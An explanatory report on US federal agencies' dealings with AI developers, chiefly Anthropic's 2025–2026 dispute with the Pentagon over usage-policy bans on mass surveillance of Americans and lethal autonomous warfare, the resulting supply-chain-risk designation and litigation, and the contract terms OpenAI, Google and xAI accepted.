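# US government pressure on AI developers: federal agencies and safety-focused labs

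## Which federal agencies deal with AI developers, and how did the relationship begin?

The United States government buys frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, tests them for dangerous abilities, and regulates the companies that build them. One developer can be involved in all three at once, dealing with different officials who want different things. By the end of July 2025, Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, had a contract with the Pentagon, a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, and a public dispute with the White House over regulation. In early 2026 its relations with the Pentagon broke down over its refusal to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that can shut a supplier out of contracts, and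 two federal courts have since ruled differently on the matter.

### Customer, tester and rule-maker

The Pentagon, officially the Department of Defense and now also the Department of War, buys AI through several offices. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sets the department's AI standards, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), and can award contracts on its own authority. The research and engineering office is also involved, and its head, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was the Pentagon's chief negotiator with Anthropic in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the supply-chain finding. Two other defence agencies decide whether a product may be used with secret data. The Defense Information Systems Agency accredits computer systems, and the Defense Counterintelligence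 and Security Agency clears companies and their staff, which took 18 months for Anthropic.

The intelligence agencies buy separately, in part through a marketplace that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, runs for them. One of them, the National Security Agency, was working with Anthropic by September 2025, according to Crouse's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (2025). Civilian departments can buy on terms that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, arranges for all of them. In August 2025, Anthropic worked with GSA to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 per agency for one year. OpenAI had made a similar offer to the executive branch alone, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. Such a low price gives a developer an early advantage,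 because an agency that has built its work around one model will find it costly to change.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department, handles testing. After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the department set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. The unit examines new models, when it can before their public release, in what is called a pre-deployment evaluation. It does not license models, and developers give it access by agreement.

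Rules for developers come largely from the White House, because Congress has been slow to legislate on AI. In 2025 the administration's most prominent voice on AI was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as its AI and crypto czar. The president issues executive orders, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns them into guidance for the agencies. These orders can set standards for the models agencies buy, which developers must meet if they want the government's business. The government can therefore regulate developers partly through its purchasing.

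### What a usage policy is

A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may do with its model, and their contract binds them to it. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller. Anthropic monitors ordinary use and can warn customers who break the rules, slow their access or end it.

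By June 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to their mission and legal powers, if the remaining safeguards were adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". That month Anthropic announced the first such exceptions, which let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering human trafficking or covert influence campaigns, or giving early warning of military action. The bans on censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons stayed in place.

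Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers before granting an exception: whether the model suits the task, the agency's legal authority, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and error, and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. Some uses, including domestic surveillance, remain prohibited even under an exception. These criteria are sensible enough for a supplier, but they also have a private company judging the oversight of a federal agency, which officials would understandably come to resent.

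Anthropic told the court that once Claude supports military operations on a partner's platform, the company has no continuing access to the model, cannot see how the military uses it and has no means of enforcing its usage policy. It said it can shape the model only before deployment. Anthropic had a reason to argue this, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to tamper with Claude in wartime. But if this account is right, the policy works like any other contract term in such settings, and a developer that learned of a breach could protest, go to court or stop supplying new versions.

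A usage policy is also different from the refusals that a developer trains into a model. A contract may permit an analyst to load a secret document, but a model trained for the general public may still decline to process it. Fixing this requires changing the model itself, as Anthropic did for its national security customers in 2025.

OpenAI had restrictions similar to Anthropic's. When it won a Pentagon award in 2025, a spokesperson said every use had to comply with the company's own policies, which then prohibited developing or using weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*.

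### The "safety-focused lab"

Anthropic, the leading example of a safety-focused lab, ties its restrictions to that identity. Safety-focused labs are developers that present preventing serious harm from AI as central to their purpose. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to work more narrowly on safety. They made it a public-benefit corporation, which under Delaware law is supposed to produce a public good as well as a profit. In its court filing, Anthropic said its guiding principle is that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest.

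No outside body awards the label, and there are reasons to doubt it. Anthropic earns its money from the technology it warns about. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, up from $1 billion nine months before. Warnings can also be profitable if they lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which was the core of Sacks's complaint in 2025. But Anthropic has also declined work from law-enforcement contractors and stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and both decisions are somewhat hard to explain by commercial motives alone.

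### Cooperation in 2024 and 2025

The relationship began well. In June 2024, two Claude models went on sale in the intelligence agencies' marketplace. Around the same time, Anthropic gave Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the British testers shared their results with their American counterparts.

On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced its own testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would jointly study how to measure models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements.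 Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that such memoranda have no legal force. The agreements gave the government early access to the models but no power to delay or forbid a release.

Claude entered classified work in November 2024, when Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business, added it to its AI platform on Amazon's cloud. The platform ran in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud standard for data classified up to secret. Anthropic and Palantir said Claude would be used to review documents, find patterns in large bodies of data and support urgent decisions, and stressed that officials would keep their authority to decide. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) said that companies such as Palantir, which had already mastered the government's contracting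 requirements, had a head start. Anthropic's most sensitive customer therefore reached Claude through Palantir.

In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security agencies and offered only to customers in classified settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them. The models are better at understanding intelligence documents and important languages, and they refuse less often when a user gives them classified material. The usage policy still applied, with an addendum for government. Anthropic says the terms broadly prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance from the start, and that the Pentagon "did not object". This is one litigant's version, but it is consistent with the Pentagon's later decisions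 to grant the company a top-secret facility clearance and expand its use of Claude.

The Pentagon's largest commitment followed on 14 July 2025, when CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon could therefore spend as much as $800 million in total, but it could also spend very little.

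Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement. This is a binding contract for research and prototypes that, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025), is exempt from some of the regulations that govern ordinary defence purchases. Anthropic was to identify where frontier models would help most, build prototypes and tune them on the Pentagon's data, and work with defence experts on how adversaries might use AI. OpenAI had received a $200 million agreement of the same type some weeks earlier, with completion due in July 2026 and a possible production contract to follow. CDAO's July announcement lists OpenAI among that day's recipients but does not mention the earlier award, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had one award ceiling or two.

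### How relations with Anthropic soured

In May 2025, while the contracts were growing, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax bill that would have barred states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. The clause surprised industry observers and outraged state governments, Brown and O'Brien reported in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* (2025). States had considered about 600 AI bills the year before and enacted about 100, and the administration argued that a patchwork of duties could slow developers down while China was catching up. Sacks called the ban the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.

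Anthropic lobbied Congress against the ban on state AI laws. The company said that it too preferred a single national standard, but that the ban would have stopped states from regulating AI without putting a federal standard in place. On 1 July the Senate rejected the ban, which by then would have lasted five years according to Bloomberg's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Amodei gave the vote as 99 to 1. Although nearly the whole Senate had taken the same side, Anthropic's opposition damaged its relations with the White House.

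The resentment at the White House was partly personal. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025), a report for the news site Semafor, described a White House meeting at which officials complained that Anthropic had hired people from the Biden administration. They named Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the AI Safety Institute when it signed its agreement with Anthropic. A third Biden official, Ben Buchanan, was advising the company. Kelly's move does look awkward, since she went from the government's testing unit to a company whose models it tests. Anthropic also employed Republicans, and Amodei later mentioned an advisory council that included senior officials from Trump's first term.

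A second disagreement, over chips, centred on Buchanan, who had helped design the Biden-era rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf states. He opposed the Trump administration's decision to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of them. The administration reasoned that American chps would draw these countries closer and crowd China out. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, saw merit in an American-led network of data centres but compared the computers in them to factories that can make both cars and tanks. In September 2025 Amodei said chips may be the "only advantage we have" over China, according to Axios' *Chips may be "only advantage we have" over China, Amodei says* (2025). Anthropic was more hawkish on this subject than the government, which in 2025 let the chipmaker Nvidia resume sales to China of a limited processor, the H20,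 in return for 15% of the revenue.

The administration also pressed AI developers over political bias. On 23 July 2025, nine days after the Pentagon awards, Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI". It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order leaves the details to OMB and allows exceptions for national security systems, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), so it affected civilian sales more than the Pentagon's classified work. Sacks publicly accused Anthropic of making woke AI, as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts.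 Amodei responded by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less biased than most major competitors. The institute had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, but its study covered a model that the company had since replaced.

The earlier dispute that most resembles the one with the Pentagon was over federal law enforcement. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cites two senior officials who said that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law-enforcement agencies because the work included surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The officials said this caused difficulty because Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. By contrast, Albergotti writes, an agency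 that has bought Microsoft Office need not worry about whether it is using Excel to count weapons or pencils.

The officials suspected that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively for political reasons, and they objected that its policy never defined domestic surveillance. The suspicion of political motives is weakly supported, since it rests on anonymous officials and, as Albergotti noted, Anthropic's position had long been in effect. The complaint about vagueness is stronger. OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which left room for monitoring with legal authority, so a contractor could at least guess what was allowed. Anthropic's policy has since become much more explicit. It now prohibits, among other things, facial recognition, predictive policing and using Claude to decide whom to investigate or arrest.

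The argument became public in October, after Clark published an essay describing AI as a "real and mysterious creature", powerful and hard to predict. Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage, and Sacks was accusing Anthropic of doing so by frightening lawmakers into rules that would burden newcomers. He also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

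Amodei replied a week later. He listed the company's federal work and its praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, then discussed SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. This is a good answer to the claim about startups, because a law is unlikely to crush companies it doesn't apply to. It does not settle the question of motive, since a company that already writes safety protocols would find the law cheaper to obey than a large rival that does not. Anthropic is also unlikely to be solely responsible for a "frenzy" of 600 bills in a single year.

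Amodei went to Washington in early December to mend relations. He met administration officials and senators from both parties, and a spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive", as Jones reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (2025). By then the disagreement had reached the Pentagon. Anthropic says defence officials first asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" in September. In January 2026, the Pentagon issued a directive demanding the same of AI suppliers in general.

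## What did the Pentagon demand of Anthropic, and what did Anthropic refuse?

The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to almost all of this but refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either. After three months of argument, the government declared Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, a security risk.

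### The January directive

Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in a strategy memorandum to its senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

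Hegseth also wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. Suppliers were to have their newest models running there within 30 days of public release, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend. One of his seven lead projects was to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A ban on autonomous warfare could well have hindered that project, depending on how many of those steps the agents were to carry out alone.

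The memorandum named no company. Anthropic had already faced the demand in autumn 2025, while it was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million staff access to leading models. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon then extended the demand to all current and future deployments of Claude. This would have changed terms that the Pentagon had been working under since March 2025.

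### The limits Anthropic dropped and the two it kept

Anthropic had loosened its policy for military users since it first made exceptions for government in 2024. By January 2026 the policy also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). During the talks Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions. In February it said publicly that the military could use Claude for missile defence.

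Fortune (2026) reported that the existing contract also barred Claude from "lethal" and "kinetic" applications, meaning those that involve physical force. This is quite possible, though it would make the contract much stricter than Anthropic's position in the talks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the existing terms as "broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both of the disputed uses. The two bans seem to have followed from these broader restrictions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the bans after the broader restrictions were gone.

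Anthropic worded its two restrictions differently in different places, and the versions do not cover quite the same things. In the sworn statement that both court orders quote, Anthropic said its terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In its complaint it wrote of "surveillance of Americans en masse" and, in one passage, of lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight". In a public statement in February, Amodei referred to "fully autonomous weapons", as quoted in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). A drone that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can call it off is arguably autonomous but is under human oversight. The word "mass" also leaves unclear how many people an agency may watch before the ban applies. A writer on the legal site Lawfare who supported Anthropic's lawsuit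 told the company that its red lines "need some refinement".

Anthropic's case against autonomous warfare was mostly technical. It had neither trained nor tested Claude for that use, and it thought an error could kill American service members or civilians. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon ran its operations.

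Anthropic's reasoning on surveillance was more mixed. It feared that Claude would gather more information about Americans than the user had intended, which is again a concern about reliability. But its larger worry seems to have been that Claude would be good at surveillance. Amodei argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance" and that existing law was not written with this in mind. A developer that doubts its own product deserves a hearing, because it probably knows the product's failures better than the customer does. It has no such advantage on civil liberties. Anthropic was relying on its values there, and told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founders' purpose in starting the company.

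### From the first meeting to the deadline

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a quarrel early in the talks. Amodei's answer outraged Michael during an exchange in early December about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December to call the company "in real time" if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions.

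Anthropic denies that it ever wanted a role in approving military decisions, and the California court found no evidence that it had sought any limits on operations beyond its usage policy. Still, both sides may have described the meeting honestly. Anthropic was apparently offering to relax its own ban in an emergency, which to the Pentagon meant that a commander under attack would have to call a software company. A flat ban would have given Anthropic no part in such a decision, so its attempt to be flexible may have made things worse.

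Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses until early March. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Anthropic's "revised POV", and Amodei restated the restrictions. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected an attempt to treat defensive weapons differently, writing that the Pentagon did not distinguish them from offensive ones.

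Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments in a long essay, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press.

News organisations reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune wrote that any direct role for Claude in the gunfire would probably have broken Anthropic's terms. Michael later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that an Anthropic executive, while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The court calls this only the "Operation Incident", but press reports in February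 linked Anthropic's questions to the raid.

The court could not tell from the government's evidence whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael cited nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the end of February that the company did not object to it. Michael also wrote in an internal memorandum that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If he was right, the restrictions had not obstructed the operation. The episode mattered because it made officials wonder what Anthropic might do next time.

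By mid-February, an unnamed Pentagon official was telling Axios that the department was close to declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and would "make sure they pay a price". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. The talks probably continued because Claude was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic's complaint quotes a press report in which one official said "we need them and we need them now".

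Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was present, and the government has not disputed her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

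These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because Hegseth needed Anthropic to believe that refusing would harm the company, and either threat would have served that purpose.

The Pentagon sent new contract language on the night of 25 February. Anthropic said the language made "virtually no progress" and that the apparent compromise came with "legalese" allowing the Pentagon to disregard the safeguards "at will", as reported in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). On the 26th Amodei refused publicly. He accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but he said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand. He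 wanted to keep supplying the military with the two restrictions in place, and promised a smooth handover if the Pentagon chose another supplier. Michael replied on X by calling him a liar. Heck nevertheless remembered the private conversations up to the 27th as "cordial and amicable", and Michael did not contradict her in his declarations.

### The announcements and the formal notices

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

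Hegseth followed on X at 5:14 p.m. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could carry on "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customer emails. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

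Anthropic was to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Its lawyers emphasize this, and it fits poorly with a fear of imminent sabotage. But the military could hardly have immediately replaced the only frontier model on its classified systems. According to press reports that Anthropic cites, the United States used Claude in a major air attack on Iran hours after the announcements.

The two sides were still negotiating. On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memorandum arguing that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat", and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here" and adding that he was "running out of time". At 8:48 that evening Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, dated the day before, designating it a supply-chain risk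 under two procurement statutes.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had difficulty reconciling Michael's email with his memorandum, and it is hard to see why an official would want to sign a contract with a company he believed was likely to commit sabotage. He may have thought a signed contract would remove the risk, or he may have been trying to get better terms in the last hours before the letters went out. Either way, the main problem was Anthropic's terms and its conduct in the talks. The federal appeals court in Washington also traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal, in an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

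The letters did not explain the risk. Michael explained it in a memorandum that Anthropic saw only after going to court. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He thought the danger had grown as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the California court ruled against the government in August 2026, and the appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other statute, ruled for the government in September.

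Finally, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic dates the order to 6 March, while the California court dates it to 5 March. The order also applied to contractors, but only to their work for the Pentagon, so it was much narrower than the boycott Hegseth had announced on X.

### Why "lawful" did not settle the matter

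In a post on 26 February, reproduced by the financial news site Finviz, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the military had "no interest" in AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He also denied that it wanted autonomous weapons that "operate without human involvement". If he meant this, the Pentagon would apparently have lost nothing by accepting the two restrictions.

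The Pentagon objected to making such a promise to a supplier. Michael held that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on how it uses the technology, according to a person familiar with the talks cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Once a restriction is in a contract, the supplier can claim that the customer has broken it, and a dispute over its meaning may arise at a very bad moment. An official could sincerely reject mass surveillance and still not want Anthropic to decide what counts as mass surveillance.

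Anthropic could not rely on a statement of intent, because it would not be binding. Officials leave, and they might change their minds in a future war. The company could not see how the military used Claude or block uses it disliked, so the wording of the contract was its only protection. The Pentagon could also influence what counted as "lawful". Congress writes the statutes, but government lawyers are usually the first to interpret them, and the Pentagon itself writes some of the most important rules on weapons.

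### Buying data on Americans

Suppose a defence agency buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. It then buys browsing histories and lists of social contacts from other brokers. Each record reveals little by itself. But a phone that is at one address every night probably belongs to someone who lives there, and its other movements may show the owner's church, doctor, friends and political meetings. An analyst could work this out for a few people in a week, while a model could do it for millions and then search the results for anyone who had attended a particular protest.

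Much of this is probably legal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. It did not decide whether an agency may buy similar records. Amodei maintained that the government can buy Americans' movements and browsing history without a warrant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude won't be allowed to engage in mass surveillance*. He told Michael that the problem with "all lawful uses" was that American law permits some domestic surveillance.

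Anthropic's restriction would have forbidden the project, at least when it covered a large part of the population. It is less clear whether the restriction would have stopped an agency from searching the same data, including millions of Americans' records, for one suspected foreign spy. Anthropic might have called that mass surveillance, and the agency would probably have called it an investigation of one person.

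In his denial, Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, which suggests that he was using the term for surveillance the law already forbids. In that sense, the Pentagon could keep its word and still buy and combine the data in the example. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, similarly prohibits national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which does not rule out lawful surveillance on a very large scale.

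There is some evidence that the negotiators saw this gap. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had proposed deleting a clause on the bulk acquisition and analysis of data. This is one side's account, reported secondhand. If it is accurate, the Pentagon asked to remove the words that would have covered the brokers' records, and Anthropic had good reason to doubt that the two sides meant the same thing by "surveillance".

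### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last rewritten in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon must test them realistically, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships and bases from sudden missile attacks, do not need this approval.

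The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike, and it does not specify how much human judgement is "appropriate". It is a policy rather than a statute, so a use of Claude that broke it might still be "lawful", and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the White House ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and to review it every year, so a use that it forbids today might be allowed after the next revision.

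An any-lawful-use clause would let the Pentagon use Claude to control armed drones that select their own targets, if senior officials first approved the weapon as the directive requires. For example, a commander could send out a group of drones, mark an area on a map, tell the system to destroy armoured vehicles there for the next two hours, and have no further part in choosing targets. No American statute specifically forbids this, though the laws of war would still require the commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm.

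Anthropic's restriction would have stopped it, since Claude would be deciding whom to kill with nobody checking. Parnell's statement might have allowed it, because a human being chose the area, the type of target and the time, which could be called "human involvement". Someone could make a similar argument about Anthropic's own phrase "without human oversight" if an officer is watching the drones on a screen but has no time to intervene.

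The restriction also permits many lethal uses. If Claude proposed a thousand targets and an officer approved each one after a few seconds, the attack would not be autonomous under Anthropic's definition or the Pentagon's, even though Claude would have done most of the choosing. Four human rights and technology groups raised a related objection in a brief supporting neither side, described in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). They argued that Anthropic's red line fails to address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous systems, which the Pentagon already uses.

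## What did the other developers agree to?

xAI, OpenAI and Google all agreed in early 2026 to what Anthropic had refused: the military could use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI says it still kept limits much like Anthropic's, and it published some of the wording. Google's terms came out through a press leak, and xAI has released nothing.

xAI signed first. By 23 February, the day before Amodei met Hegseth, a defence official had confirmed the deal for xAI's model Grok, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal". OpenAI announced one four days later. Neither company could replace Anthropic at once, because their models were not yet ready to run on classified networks, according to the blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

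### OpenAI's agreement of 27 February

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced three red lines under which its technology would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also published a few paragraphs of the contract, which are narrower than the red lines and let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety procedures.

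The weapons clause bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it has no effect unless another rule requires that control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. If senior officials had approved drones that hunt armoured vehicles in a marked area, the published clause would therefore probably let OpenAI's model choose the targets, whereas Anthropic's restriction would not. OpenAI's clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same weakness because it covers only decisions that already need human approval.

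Under the original text, the Pentagon would handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and with the main laws and orders on intelligence gathering. The text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a weak promise because almost every government programme has some constraints. It did not mention the records that agencies buy from data brokers, which had been one of Amodei's main worries.

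After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced additional language on 2 March. The new text bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and extends this to "deliberate" tracking or monitoring with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. On paper, the amended clause goes further than Anthropic's restriction because it names purchased data and is not limited to "mass" surveillance.

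The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken it. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that when an agency collects Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, it calls this incidental collection and considers it legal. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson is not a neutral witness, because he co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds. But the Pentagon's spokesman had also seemed to use the word only for monitoring that is already illegal.

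When asked on X whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". But The Intercept cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes defence agencies collecting such data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location records with its lawyers' approval. If Mulligan's answer reflected what OpenAI's negotiators believed, they may have thought the original clause covered more than it did.

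OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, which seems to hold the Pentagon to the testing rules in that version. But the weapons clause gives no date for "Department policy", and the "applicable" directives on intelligence are also undated. Since the White House has ordered a new version of the directive, the Pentagon could argue that "policy" means the policy in force at the time. The unpublished parts of the contract may deal with this.

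### Limits in the model and limits in the contract

OpenAI relies less on this wording than on its technical safeguards. A limit in a contract is a promise by the customer, and the developer can enforce it only after learning of a breach. Both parties must agree to change the limit, but the Pentagon's lawyers interpret it from day to day.

Technical limits apply when the model is used. Developers train a model to refuse some requests and can run classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI calls its safeguards a "safety stack" and says it keeps "full discretion" over them. OpenAI can therefore change them without the Pentagon's consent, and the Pentagon can't remove them by reinterpreting the law.

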